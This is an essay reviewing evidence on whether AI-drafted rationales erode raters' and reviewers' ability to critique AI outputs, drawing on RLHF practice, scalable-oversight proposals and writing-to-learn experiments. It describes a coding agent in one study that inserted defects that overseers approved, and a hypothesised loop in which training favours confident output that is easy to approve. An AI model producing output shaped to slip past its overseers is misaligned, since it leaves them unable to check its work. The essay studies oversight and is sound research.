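# Does AI drafting weaken the skill of critiquing AI outputs?

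## What overseers write, and how AI drafting could weaken it

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge the models' outputs, and often ask them to explain their judgments. Suppose a rater sees a user's question and answers from two models. The rater must pick the better answer, say how much better it is, and explain the choice in a sentence or two. The rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and within seconds gets a fluent explanation that the first answer covers everything the user asked for and the second skips a requirement. The explanation seems right, so the rater trims it a little and submits it.

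*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia collected more than 40,000 such comparisons from over 6,400 raters. Raters compared two answers on a six-point scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They also scored each answer for helpfulness and explained each score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other answer. The guidelines allowed web searches but banned text copied from ChatGPT or similar tools.

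Bans like this are hard to enforce. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they took to be model-written. The paper also cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, one such platform, admit to using models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI on the survey itself.

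### From a rating to a trained model

Ratings matter because developers train on them. Once raters have compared enough pairs of answers, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a rater would score an answer. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wang and colleagues point out that developers still need it for work that no program can grade, such as writing an engaging story. If raters consistently miss a certain kind of mistake, the reward model learns to miss it too.

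In the ordinary form of the method, the reward model learns only from the rater's grade, not from the written explanation, or rationale. The rationale still matters because it lets a second person check whether the rater read the answers properly. Writing it may also make the rater look harder at the answers before settling on a grade. Most of the worry about AI drafting depends on this last possibility.

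Some training methods use the overseer's words directly. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an output, and *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment that used rubric scores as the reward. Each of the 402 prompts had about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. After training, the number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. A badly worded criterion would presumably have steered the model just as strongly. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system in which models draft and refine rubrics. It recommends that human experts always review the result, and expects the system to save an enormous amount of time over writing from scratch.

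Expert reviewers of a model's code or research write critiques that state what is wrong with an output, where, and why it matters. Researchers at AI companies have to account for work that is nominally their own. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite company reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They propose that auditors make the responsible staff explain, without AI help, how a design works, how the code behaves and what the results show. Raters, reviewers and researchers all count as overseers here because developers use their judgment to train, evaluate or approve an AI system's work.

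### When the work is too hard to judge

Human feedback becomes unreliable when the person giving it cannot tell good work from bad. "Scalable oversight" refers to both this problem and the methods meant to solve it. Bodkin and colleagues quote two standard definitions: making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the research as a search for techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones.

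*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) outlines the main proposals. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. Recursive reward modelling gives part of the judging to learned evaluators, in a hierarchy that ultimately depends on human judgment. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a solution as well as its result. These methods reduce how much a person has to judge, but someone must still be able to recognise a bad argument or step. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, which leaves much of the oversight to ordinary ratings, rubrics and reviews.

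### What a person might lose

AI drafting, in which a model produces the first full version of a text and a person edits or accepts it, could weaken an overseer's critiques in three ways. First, the overseer may understand the case less well. A rater who never had to work out why the second of two answers fails may not notice that the first contains a false date, and may pick the wrong winner. Second, the overseer may lose skill, which researchers call deskilling. After months of accepting drafts, a person may find it harder to build a reasoned judgment even without the tool. Third, the written critique may misrepresent the overseer's judgment, even if their understanding and skill are intact. A rater may see exactly what is wrong with an answer and still submit a paragraph that gives a different reason, or sounds more confident than they are, because the draft did.

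There is some evidence of such drift. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which a model's opinionated suggestions changed both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards. It also cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which heavy use of a model altered writers' meaning and stance. Velutharambath and colleagues cite the same work for the stronger claim that even light editing by a model can change what a text means.

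Each loss needs its own test. A single session can show that people understood a case less well, but to detect deskilling, researchers need to test people again weeks or months later, without the tool. To tell whether an AI draft altered what a person wrote, researchers need to record that person's own view before showing them the draft.

All this is easy to confuse with automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It includes both overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and acting on its wrong advice. The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found this bias in work much like a rater's. People reviewing labels suggested by an AI corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort. Mental load makes the bias worse, according to a systematic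 review that *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites. A rater with a long queue and a plausible draft works under these conditions.

But a person can defer to a machine and still be competent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes reviewers who defer to an aid from those whose competence has decayed, and both from experts who have lost track of the current situation. Removing the aid helps distinguish deference from decay, because a reviewer who was only deferring should recover, while one whose competence has decayed will not.

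### The argument in five steps

The case against AI drafting is a chain of five claims:

1. Composing a text builds understanding of its subject.
2. AI drafting removes some of that work.
3. The loss outlasts the task.
4. It carries over to critiquing what AI models produce.
5. Weaker critiques make oversight worse.

Any of these claims could be true even if the next one is false. The main evidence for the claim about composing comes from classroom experiments on writing-to-learn, which compare students who write about a subject with students who study it some other way.

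Su and colleagues had 398 crowd workers write at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using four short source summaries. One group worked without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third had an assistant that coached but would not draft until the writer had stated a position and a supporting point. Writing logs showed that text from the ordinary chatbot made up 47% of the average final essay, against 27% in the group that had to state a position first. The chatbot users saved no time, averaging 23.3 minutes of writing against 22.6 for people without AI. The chatbot supplied much of the wording, but it is less clear how much thinking it replaced.

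Testing people after the AI is taken away can help show whether the loss lasts. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost an AI helper solved 76% of reading problems, compared with 89% for people who never had one. The gap is sizeable, but the test took place in the same session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews this and similar experiments and concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. It also covers a decision-making experiment in which Karny and colleagues detected no later decline.

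Evidence from working professionals is scarcer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts the best-known case, which comes from colonoscopy. After AI assistance became routine, experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only nineteen doctors, and that secondary measures of detection did not fall significantly. Relying heavily on this result would be a mistake, and spotting a growth on a screen is in any case very different from writing a critique.

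The second half of the experiment by Su and colleagues is the closest test of whether composing helps people critique AI text. After writing, everyone judged eight AI-generated passages about the same four sources without AI help. Four were sound, and the others either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support. Overall accuracy was about 62% to 66% across the groups, with no significant difference. When people detected a flaw, those who had first been made to state a position named its type correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% for users of the ordinary chatbot. They also finished faster, in 17.4 minutes compared with 22.2.

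This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 90.4% counts only flaws that people had already spotted, and each group spotted a somewhat different set. Across all the flawed passages, the share that people both caught and classified correctly was 44% against 38%, which is not a significant difference. The group that stated a position first also had an assistant that coached them, and most of their prompts went to the coaching mode, so coaching may explain as much of the benefit as composing does. If composing were what mattered, the people who wrote entirely by themselves should have done very well, but they took 21.0 minutes over the passages, almost as long as the chatbot users, and were not significantly more accurate overall. The passages also drew on the sources that people had just written about, so the experiment measures how well people understood that material and cannot show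 whether a general skill of critique grows or fades.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes closer to measuring skill. It reports that people who assessed news items with an AI's help got worse at detecting fake ones without it. Trattner notes that the four-week study had no comparison group that went without AI, so something else may have caused the decline.

The harm to oversight has been argued more than measured. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop but offers no new data. In this loop, tired or detached overseers approve a plan because its rationale reads well, developers count the approval as a success, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed output that is even easier to approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people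 overseeing a coding agent that sometimes inserted a defect. People readily found the defect when it made a test fail. When nothing failed, they often ran only generic checks and missed the defect while feeling highly confident, so a sincere approval can be very weak evidence that the code is correct.

Data collectors have some protection. Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each item and kept the three grades that agreed best, which should filter out one careless rater. This would help much less if three raters had all accepted text from the same chatbot, because their agreement would look like reliability.

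A good argument on the other side is that a person with a strong tool may catch more errors than a person without one. Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how this can be true and still leave people worse at catching errors when the tool fails. In their illustration, an organisation with an excellent automated checker detects 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% for one with a mediocre checker. But staff with the excellent checker stop practising, and when it first fails they detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff used to the mediocre one. The inputs are assumptions, so the figures are not estimates of how large either effect would be in practice.

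### The missing study

No published study appears to have followed working raters, expert reviewers or AI researchers through all five steps. Gan and Gan find a similar gap in related research on automated checking, where records from medicine and aviation show weaker unaided performance but none isolates lost practice as the cause. Most of the other evidence comes from students and crowd workers. Crowd workers are a tolerable stand-in for general raters but a poor one for specialists, such as the science and coding raters whom Wang and colleagues required to have a relevant degree or experience in software engineering.

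Gan and Gan propose a trial that would give teams an automated checking tool in random order, periodically take it away, and ask people to find errors without it, including planted ones. The trial would also assign extra training at random, to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline. It would have to be large, because with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error on a team's measured skill is about twice the single-period loss in their illustration. Trattner's similar protocol for fact-checking adds a group that keeps practising without AI. Without that group, a flat score could mean either that the tool did no harm or that it kept people from improving.

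## Classroom experiments on whether writing improves understanding

Education researchers have spent decades testing whether writing about a subject improves understanding of it, mostly with schoolchildren. Some of the most detailed experiments appear in *How Writing Shapes Thinking* (1987), for which Langer and Applebee had American high school students study textbook passages in different ways and then tested the students' knowledge.

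The research began with six eleventh-graders who thought aloud as they worked. Students answering short questions searched the passage for each answer, wrote it down and never went back to it. Note-takers followed the passage paragraph by paragraph and spent little time on how its ideas fitted together. Essay writers had to choose the two or three most important reasons for industrial growth and then find support for them. One noticed that an opening paragraph had "nothing to back it up" and went back to fix it. Across four recordings of each task, students voiced 1,033 separate thoughts while writing essays, 556 while taking notes and 523 while answering questions.

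Of these tasks, the essay is the most like a rater's rationale, because the writer has to take a position and defend it with evidence from a text they can consult while writing.

### Deeper knowledge of fewer ideas

Langer and Applebee then ran a larger experiment with 208 ninth- and eleventh-graders, roughly 14 to 17 years old. Within each class, they randomly assigned students to study a passage however they normally would, take notes on it, answer twenty short questions about it, or write an analytic essay. Everyone had 35 minutes and kept the passage throughout. Four weeks later, without the passage, the students took a multiple-choice test and wrote a new essay. They also took a word-association test before reading, straight after the task and again at four weeks, writing down whatever came to mind for each of five key concepts. Scorers gave credit for associations that showed real understanding.

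On the multiple-choice test, all the groups did about equally well, with roughly half the answers right. On the association test, the essay writers did worst. Immediately after the task, ninth-graders who had written essays averaged 17.8, compared with 22.8 for those who had studied normally. But the essay writers' scores fell by only 3% over the next four weeks, while those of the note-takers and normal studiers fell by more than 10%.

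When students had to write a new essay that built an argument from memory, the essay writers outscored the normal studiers by 2.7 points in ninth grade and 3.2 in eleventh. These gaps are between 0.4 and 0.5 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Practice could explain some of the difference, since the essay writers had already written one essay about the same passage. But eleventh-graders who had only answered short questions wrote new essays that were just as good.

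In a third experiment, with 112 students, Langer and Applebee split one passage into 81 ideas and another into 50, and checked which ideas each student used while writing and which the student later recalled. This time one group read and studied without writing anything, and another wrote a summary of 200 to 250 words. The students did the task on day one, and the table shows recall on days two and six for 57 or 58 of them.

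| Study task | Share of the passage's ideas used in the writing | All ideas recalled | Recall of ideas the student had written about | Students who captured the gist well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | none | 11.3%, then 10.0% | none | 23%, then 23% |
| Short questions | 26.0% | 11.6%, then 12.1% | 29.4%, then 24.1% | 29%, then 24% |
| Summary | 19.2% | 16.2%, then 14.6% | 39.0%, then 32.1% | 31%, then 38% |
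| Analytic essay | 15.3% | 16.5%, then 15.8% | 52.1%, then 43.4% | 73%, then 55% |

The essay writers used the fewest ideas and remembered the largest share of them. They were also much more likely to capture the overall sense of the passage, with eight of them (73%) doing so, although there were only eleven students in the group.

Langer and Applebee conclude that analytic writing makes students think harder about fewer ideas, which they then remember longer, while short-answer questions help them recall a good deal of specific information for a short time. The table supports the claim that students think harder about fewer ideas, but gives much less support to the claim that they remember those ideas longer. The essay writers remembered more, but between day two and day six all three writing groups lost about 17% or 18% of the ideas they had written about and at first remembered. In the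 four-week experiment the essay writers forgot more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The claim about short questions is also weak. Students who answered them covered more of the passage than anyone else, but a day later they recalled barely more of it than students who had only read. The association test in the four-week experiment is better evidence for breadth, since the question group outscored the essay group right after the task.

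Essay writers could also choose which ideas to use, and presumably chose ones they already understood, whereas students who answered the questions had to address the ideas those questions covered. This probably explains some of the gap between 52% and 29%.

For raters, the most useful finding is that the benefit was narrow. Students recalled only about 4% to 6% of the ideas they had left out of their writing. Langer and Applebee had hoped that writing about a passage would push students to review all of it, but they judged such effects "minimal at best". Similarly, explaining what is wrong with one answer should help a rater understand and remember that flaw, but it gives little reason to expect the rater to notice a mistake in the other answer. The parallel is loose because recalling a passage differs from checking it for mistakes, but the finding is evidence against the idea that writing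 a rationale makes people read everything more carefully.

The difficulty of the passage also seems to matter. One passage, on American economic growth after the Civil War, was hard to follow. Students who only read it scored 3.7 on the association test the next day, no better than the 4.9 scored by students who had never seen it, while the essay writers scored 12.1. On an easier passage about postwar Russia, the essay writers scored 7.3 and the readers 7.5. These groups had only 7 to 14 students each, so the exact figures mean little. Still, it would make sense if writing helped most with material that people cannot take in just by reading it.

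### What an effect of 0.30 means

A single experiment with eleven essay writers is weak evidence. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12. Meta-analyses like this one put different tests on one scale by dividing the difference between the writing and comparison groups' average scores by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.30. *Learning through writing* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023), a review of the meta-analysis for teachers, reports a total of 6,235 pupils and a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.41.

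Among 100 pupils who learned a topic without writing about it, ranked from best score to worst, an effect of 0.30 would move a pupil from the middle to about 38th place if scores follow the usual bell curve. If one pupil were picked at random from a class that wrote and one from a class that did not, the writer would have the higher score about 58% of the time. This is a worthwhile gain for a classroom activity that needs few resources, but plenty of pupils who did no writing would still outscore plenty who did.

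Graham and colleagues found no significant differences in effect between types of writing. Clearing House Unterricht lists an average effect of 0.42 for argumentative writing, 0.34 for informational writing and 0.33 for journals. A critique is a kind of argument, so the first figure may be the most relevant, but it comes from only seven experiments and has a confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.67.

The same caution applies to the breakdowns by test format and by random assignment. The average effect was 0.38 on open-ended tests but only 0.10 on multiple-choice tests, where the interval included zero. Langer and Applebee saw much the same pattern, with no benefit on multiple choice and some benefit when students had to produce an argument. The average effect was 0.21 in experiments that randomly assigned pupils and 0.42 in those that did not. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, the pupil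 in the middle of a line of 100 would move up to about 42nd place. An experiment with around 130 people per group, roughly the size of the one by Su and colleagues, would fail to detect a true effect of 0.21 more often than not.

Some experiments have found larger effects. Clearing House Unterricht describes an experiment by Hand, Hohenshell and Prain in which 73 tenth-graders wrote a textbook article about biotechnology for younger students. Half the classes then wrote a newspaper article on the topic, while the others did worksheets and similar exercises. The classes that wrote twice scored 0.70 standard deviations higher on the next test and 1.09 higher eight weeks later. This is some of the better evidence that a benefit can last. However, each group had only two classes, so a good teacher or a lively class could have caused much of the difference.

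*The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004), an earlier meta-analysis of 48 school programmes, found a small positive effect on achievement. Clearing House Unterricht reports that the newer average of 0.30 is higher than those of earlier meta-analyses, and trusts it more because Graham and colleagues had more experiments and stricter rules for including them.

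Bangert-Drowns and colleagues found larger effects in longer programmes and when teachers prompted pupils to reflect on their own understanding. Effects were smaller in grades 6 to 8 and with longer writing assignments. The newer meta-analysis also found larger effects with reflection prompts (0.40) than without them (0.15), but the difference was not statistically significant, and effects were no smaller in middle schools than in other schools. The result about longer assignments is mildly encouraging for rating work, where a rationale may be only 50 words long, because it gives no sign that people need to write at length to benefit.

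### Is it composing, or just remembering?

Writing about something usually means recalling it, and psychologists have long known that recall alone, which they call retrieval practice, helps people learn. *Cognitive Processes in Writing-to-Learn* (Peters, 2025) describes an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke in which 120 undergraduates studied short texts and then either reread them or tried to recall them. A week later, those who had practised recalling remembered 56% of the material, compared with 42% for those who had reread it.

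Perhaps, then, composing does not itself improve understanding. If so, a rater who first looked away from the screen and recalled what was in the answers could let a model write every rationale and lose nothing.

In *Understanding the cognitive processes involved in writing to learn*, Arnold, Umanath and colleagues (2017) gave 100 undergraduates one of four tasks on two astronomy passages. Some highlighted the passages and some took notes, both with the text in front of them. The others put the text away and wrote either an essay or everything they could remember. Two days later, the essay and recall groups did better than the highlighting and note-taking groups.

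The comparisons within those pairs showed no advantage for composing. Yana Weinstein, in *Not All Writing Leads to More Learning*, points out that note-takers learned no more than highlighters, and that essay writers learned no more than people who simply wrote down what they remembered, even though the essays took much longer. She also cites five experiments in which writing a summary was no better than rereading. People whose responses were more like essays did do better on the test, but this may be because stronger students both write better essays and get better marks.

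*Two routes to the same place* (Arnold, Eliseev and colleagues, 2021) tested the retrieval explanation more directly. Students wrote essays about the same astronomy passages, either from memory or with the passage beside them. Those writing from memory did not learn more, although they should have if retrieval alone explained the benefit of writing. In the larger of two experiments, with 114 undergraduates, the two groups scored 61% and 60% on multiple-choice questions two days later, and both scored 41% on problems that required reasoning from the passage. A smaller experiment with 54 students also found no significant difference.

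Arnold and colleagues think there is a trade-off. Students who had the passage beside them did not practice retrieval, but they covered more of the content, and independent readers rated their essays as better written. After adjusting for how much content each essay contained, the researchers found that students who wrote from memory learned more, so retrieval probably helped. The open-book writers also took about three minutes longer, so they learned less per minute.

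Raters nearly always have the answers in front of them, so the open-book essay is the better comparison for their work. Langer and Applebee's students also kept their passages, and the essay writers still remembered more than the readers. This is some evidence that retrieval isn't the whole explanation. Retrieval could still have played a part, because these students tended to start from their own ideas and return to the text to check them, so they were probably recalling much of it anyway.

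Peters compared writing with merely thinking about writing. In her main experiment, 116 university students read a text for ten minutes, put it away and spent fifteen minutes on one of four tasks, all of which involved remembering the text. They wrote an essay, wrote down everything they could remember, planned an essay in their heads, or recalled the text in their heads. Two days later, the groups did equally well on multiple-choice questions, but those who had written did better on short-answer questions that required them to connect several facts.

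This suggests that writing adds something to retrieval. It is less clear that composing makes the difference, because students who wrote essays did no better than those who just wrote down what they remembered. Writing may simply keep people on task. The experiment was online, so nobody could see whether the students assigned to think were doing so. Every minute, a prompt told them to type the first word that came to mind, which was meant to hold their attention but could just as easily have distracted them.

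These experiments suggest that composing is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of writing. Retrieval clearly explains some of it, and attention alone may explain more. Composing's own contribution would come from choosing and organising points, which open-book writers seem to do more of. A model does this work when it writes the first draft.

### Finding out what you do not know

Peters also asked students to rate their own knowledge on a seven-point scale before and after the task. Ratings fell by 0.90 points among the writers and by 0.38 among the thinkers. People seem to finish reading thinking they have understood the material, then discover gaps in their understanding when they try to write about it.

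For a rater, this could matter more than any gain in memory. Raters who find they can't explain why one answer is better may reread both, but with a model's draft they wouldn't find this out. But Peters did not show that the writers' lower ratings were more accurate. Across all the students, knowledge ratings two days later correlated only weakly with short-answer scores (about 0.25). Some writers may have just felt discouraged.

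The drop in confidence also depends on the task. In a later experiment, Peters had 40 students read two texts and then either write down what they remembered or write an essay combining the two. Ratings fell in the recall group but not among the essay writers. Peters thinks combining sources helped the essay writers develop their understanding as they wrote. Comparing two answers is arguably more like writing the combined essay, so a rater might not experience the useful drop in confidence.

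### How far this carries over to overseers

Most of the people in these experiments were school pupils, and nearly all the rest were undergraduates. Klein and Boscolo (2016), in *Trends in Research on Writing as a Learning Activity*, note that the field has traditionally studied schools and has only more recently turned to learning in the professions. If Langer and Applebee are right that writing does least for people who already understand the material, an experienced programmer reviewing routine code may learn very little from writing about it, while a pupil new to the Great Depression can learn a lot from writing about that.

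The tests also measured what people knew about a subject. None of them involved judging a new text and saying what was wrong with it. Knowing more about the subject must help with that, but it would be surprising if the full average effect of 0.30 on school tests carried over to critique.

The comparison groups are a bigger problem. They read, highlighted, filled in worksheets, or did less writing than the treatment groups. Graham and colleagues excluded experiments in which the comparison group also used writing to learn, unless the treatment group spent more time writing. None of the experiments described here asked people to edit a finished draft, which is what a rater with a chatbot does.

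Editing could fall almost anywhere between reading and writing. A rater who rebuilds the draft's argument does most of what Langer and Applebee's essay writers did, while one who only fixes a comma does less than the students who answered short questions. So people probably lose less than the 0.30 effect when they edit a draft instead of writing their own, unless the draft misleads them. In that case, they could end up worse off than if they had only read the answers. Experiments in which people write essays with help from AI come closer to the right comparison.

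## Which parts of drafting and revising change the writer's mind

Psychologists disagree about which parts of writing change what a person thinks. How much a rater loses by editing a model's draft instead of writing their own depends on the answer.

### How ideas get onto the page

Much of the research starts with Linda Flower and John Hayes, who asked people to think aloud as they wrote. The blog post *the process of writing* (2026) traces the popular idea that writing is thinking partly to their 1981 paper. Flower and Hayes describe three processes. Planning means coming up with ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating means turning ideas into sentences, and reviewing means reading and editing what is already there. Writers don't do these in order. They plan in the middle of a sentence, and sometimes revise before they have written a word. On this account, writers make discoveries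 because they have to solve the problem of getting a point across to a particular reader.

In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later dropped planning and revision from the list of basic processes. *The Work of Writing* (Galbraith and Baaijen, 2018) explains that, in the newer model, people propose an idea, put it into words, get the words onto the page and evaluate the result at every step. Planning and revising are different uses of those four abilities. If this is right, a rater who starts from an AI draft skips proposing ideas and most of the wording, and is left with evaluating.

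Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia proposed that inexperienced writers produce sensible text with little planning or problem-solving through "knowledge telling". The writer takes a cue from the assignment or the type of text, writes down whatever comes to mind, checks that it is on topic and uses it as the next cue. Skilled writers can also use a harder process, "knowledge transforming", in which they go back and forth between working out what they believe and how to make it convincing. A writer trying to strengthen an argument might look for an example, fail to find a good one and start to doubt the argument.

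Raters can do either. "The first answer is more complete and better organised" is a typical example of knowledge telling, because people can write it about almost any pair of answers without thinking much about them.

Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988), in *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, had 36 schoolchildren and six adults think aloud as they planned an essay on whether children should choose their own school subjects. Those whose main point was little more than a yes or no typically reached it in about 15 seconds, while those who reached a qualified or original point typically took more than six minutes. The slower group also did far more knowledge-transforming work, such as checking whether their ideas fitted together. All four people with an original point were adults, so age and education could explain much of the difference, but the pattern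 also held, more weakly, among people at the same level of schooling.

In a second experiment, 64 students wrote a page about an occupation that people don't appreciate enough. The researchers then showed them statements of their essay's main point, some deliberately skewed toward a side issue. One essay argued that school caretakers deserve more credit for keeping schools running, and the skewed version made it largely about vandals. Students judged the statements from memory. Seven of the eight fifth-graders who saw only a skewed version said it put their point more clearly than their essay had, compared with one of the eight eleventh-graders.

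Adult raters differ from ten-year-olds, but something similar could plausibly happen to a rater who has only a vague reason for preferring an answer. They might see a fluent draft that stresses a minor flaw as a better version of what they meant.

These accounts mostly assume that people retrieve ideas from memory and then work on them. David Galbraith thinks that many ideas do not exist in finished form until someone writes them. In his theory, what a person knows about a topic is spread across a huge number of connections, as in an artificial neural network, and one sentence can express only some of it. The writer reacts to that sentence, and that reaction becomes the next sentence.

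Galbraith and Baaijen illustrate this with an invented student explaining why a balance beam tips. The student writes that the heavier side goes down, then adds that this is true if the weights are in the same position. The student then realises that a weight near the centre might not tip the beam, and ends by wondering whether weight and distance both matter. A rater might likewise type that the second answer is better because it cites its sources, then reread that sentence and realise that the sources don't support the answer.

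Galbraith and Baaijen cite a study in which Klein had university students think aloud while writing explanations of simple scientific phenomena. A substantial minority of the students whose explanations improved wrote down an explanation and then immediately rejected it.

### What the keystrokes showed

If understanding comes from solving problems, it should grow when writers plan each sentence carefully, whereas Galbraith's view predicts that it grows when they write quickly and correct themselves as they go. Both views predict that reorganising the whole text also improves understanding.

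Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, tested these predictions on 84 students at the University of Groningen and analyzed data from 78 of them. The students spent ten minutes listing ideas about whether our growing dependence on computers and the internet is good. The researchers then took the lists away and gave the students five minutes to plan, randomly assigning them to write either a structured outline or a one-sentence summary of their opinion. Everyone then had 30 minutes to write an article for the university newspaper, while software recorded every keystroke. Before and after writing, the students rated how much they felt they knew about the topic on a scale from 1 to 7.

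Baaijen and Galbraith reduced the keystroke logs to two scores. The first describes how much a writer restructured the text, and combines measures such as how often the writer left the current sentence to work elsewhere in the text, how much they inserted into earlier passages, and how closely the final order of the sentences matches the order in which they wrote them. The second describes how spontaneously the writer produced each sentence. Some writers paused for a long time and then typed a clean run of words, while others paused briefly, typed a short burst and changed it straight away.

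Students who restructured more reported larger gains in understanding, but the correlation was only 0.24, so restructuring accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Spontaneous sentences were also associated with larger gains, but only among students who had planned with a single sentence. Students who had made an outline generally reported small gains, and the more spontaneously they wrote, the smaller their gains were.

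Baaijen and Galbraith think this is because an outline has already settled what each sentence will say, so writing only translates the plan into prose. A model's draft settles far more than an outline does, and the rater didn't even choose the order of the points. If they are right, most of what a rater can still gain from editing comes from restructuring the draft, and very little from touching up its sentences. A 50-word rationale has hardly any structure to change, so restructuring would matter more in a long code review or a critique of a research paper.

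The evidence is fairly weak. Baaijen and Galbraith assigned the plans at random, but not the way people wrote, so students may have typed faster and moved more text around because they were already making progress. The sample is also small for an analysis with so many interactions, and one apparently significant interaction disappeared when the researchers removed a single unusual student. The students rated themselves immediately before writing, so the ratings may have missed what some of them learned while outlining.

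A bigger problem is that the gains are self-rated. The ratings have some validity, since in Galbraith's earlier experiments they correlated at about 0.7, under some conditions, with the number of new ideas people produced after writing. But new ideas can be wrong, and in Peters's experiment self-rated knowledge was only weakly related to test scores. A rater could therefore feel much surer about the two answers after writing a rationale and still have picked the wrong one.

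Two experienced writing tutors also graded the articles, and students who felt they had learned more did not generally write better ones. Among students who had no outline and restructured a lot, spontaneous sentences were associated with worse articles. Baaijen and Galbraith therefore suggest drafting loosely from a statement of one's overall view and organising the text afterwards. They also warn that learning to write well is not necessarily the same as learning through writing. For a company that collects rationales, this means polish was a poor guide to how much thinking a rater had done, even before chatbots made polished writing easy to produce.

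A finished text can also hide the thinking that produced it. Galbraith and Baaijen describe a student who had set out the good and bad effects of the internet and needed a conclusion. She asked whether people should ban it, decided they shouldn't, and wrote that what matters is moderation. This reminded her of a slogan from the alcohol industry, which she tried out on online games and health insurance forms. She then wrote a phrase about enjoying the internet in moderation, made it her title, deleted all the paragraphs that had led to it and wrote a short new ending.

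This discovery is modest, and a chatbot could have supplied it in a second. But she would then have had to decide whether she agreed with it without having tried it out on anything. Readers of the final article couldn't tell whether she had made the discovery herself or got it from a chatbot, and readers of a rater's final rationale can't tell this about the rater's ideas either.

There is better evidence that having to persuade someone improves understanding. Galbraith and Baaijen describe an experiment by Klein, Haug and Arcon in which pupils in grades 5 to 7 wrote to persuade a reader how to classify a mammal. Some pupils got prompts asking for reasons, a rival classification and an argument against that rival. They wrote better texts and also did better on a later classification test. Pupils whose prompts listed relevant features of the animals also improved at classifying, but not at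 writing. Unlike in the keystroke experiment, the researchers assigned the prompts and tested what pupils could do. Rating guidelines could easily do something similar by asking raters to make the best case for the answer they rejected.

### Revising as criticism

Revising is closer to an overseer's work than drafting is, because a writer who revises is criticising a text. In a 1986 model, Flower, Hayes and three colleagues separate detecting a fault from diagnosing it and repairing it. A writer may notice that a paragraph doesn't work, and even fix it by starting again, without knowing what was wrong with it. A rater can score a text after only detecting its faults, but has to diagnose them to write a critique.

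Sommers (1980), in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, compared 20 first-year university students with 20 experienced writers, including journalists, editors and academics. Everyone wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. The students knew how to fix words and phrases but not how to revise a whole essay. When Sommers asked why they hadn't changed more, a typical student answered "I knew something larger was wrong" and added that moving words around wouldn't help. These students had noticed a problem but couldn't diagnose it. The experienced writers used their early drafts to find out what their argument was, and revised with a critical reader in mind.

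Sommers relied partly on interviews, and experienced writers may flatter themselves when they describe how they work. But detection and diagnosis also differed in the experiment by Su and colleagues, where stating a position first seemed to help people name flaws but not spot them. That result has problems too, so together the two studies are only modest evidence that writing helps diagnosis more than detection.

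If writing a critique helps most when the rater has to work out why something seems off, AI drafting takes over the most helpful part. The rater reads about a fault in the AI's draft and stops feeling that something is off, whether or not that fault was what bothered them.

Writers can get stuck on their own drafts as well as on AI drafts. James (1987), in a master's thesis, starts from the premise that text students have already written can become so prominent that they fail to think of alternatives. One of Sommers's experienced writers distrusted any catchy phrase in an early draft, and found it easier to change things after a day or two. Some raters may well find a chatbot's paragraph easier to throw out than one they worked on themselves.

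### Learning from other people's texts

Perhaps people can get most of the benefit by criticising texts without drafting any. In *To give is better than to receive*, Lundstrom and Baker (2009) studied 91 students in nine writing classes at an English-language institute. Some students reviewed other people's papers but got no comments from classmates. Others learned to use such comments but reviewed nothing. The reviewers' own writing improved more. In a 2011 experiment by Cho and MacArthur, undergraduates who reviewed other students' lab reports later wrote better ones than undergraduates who had only read such reports.

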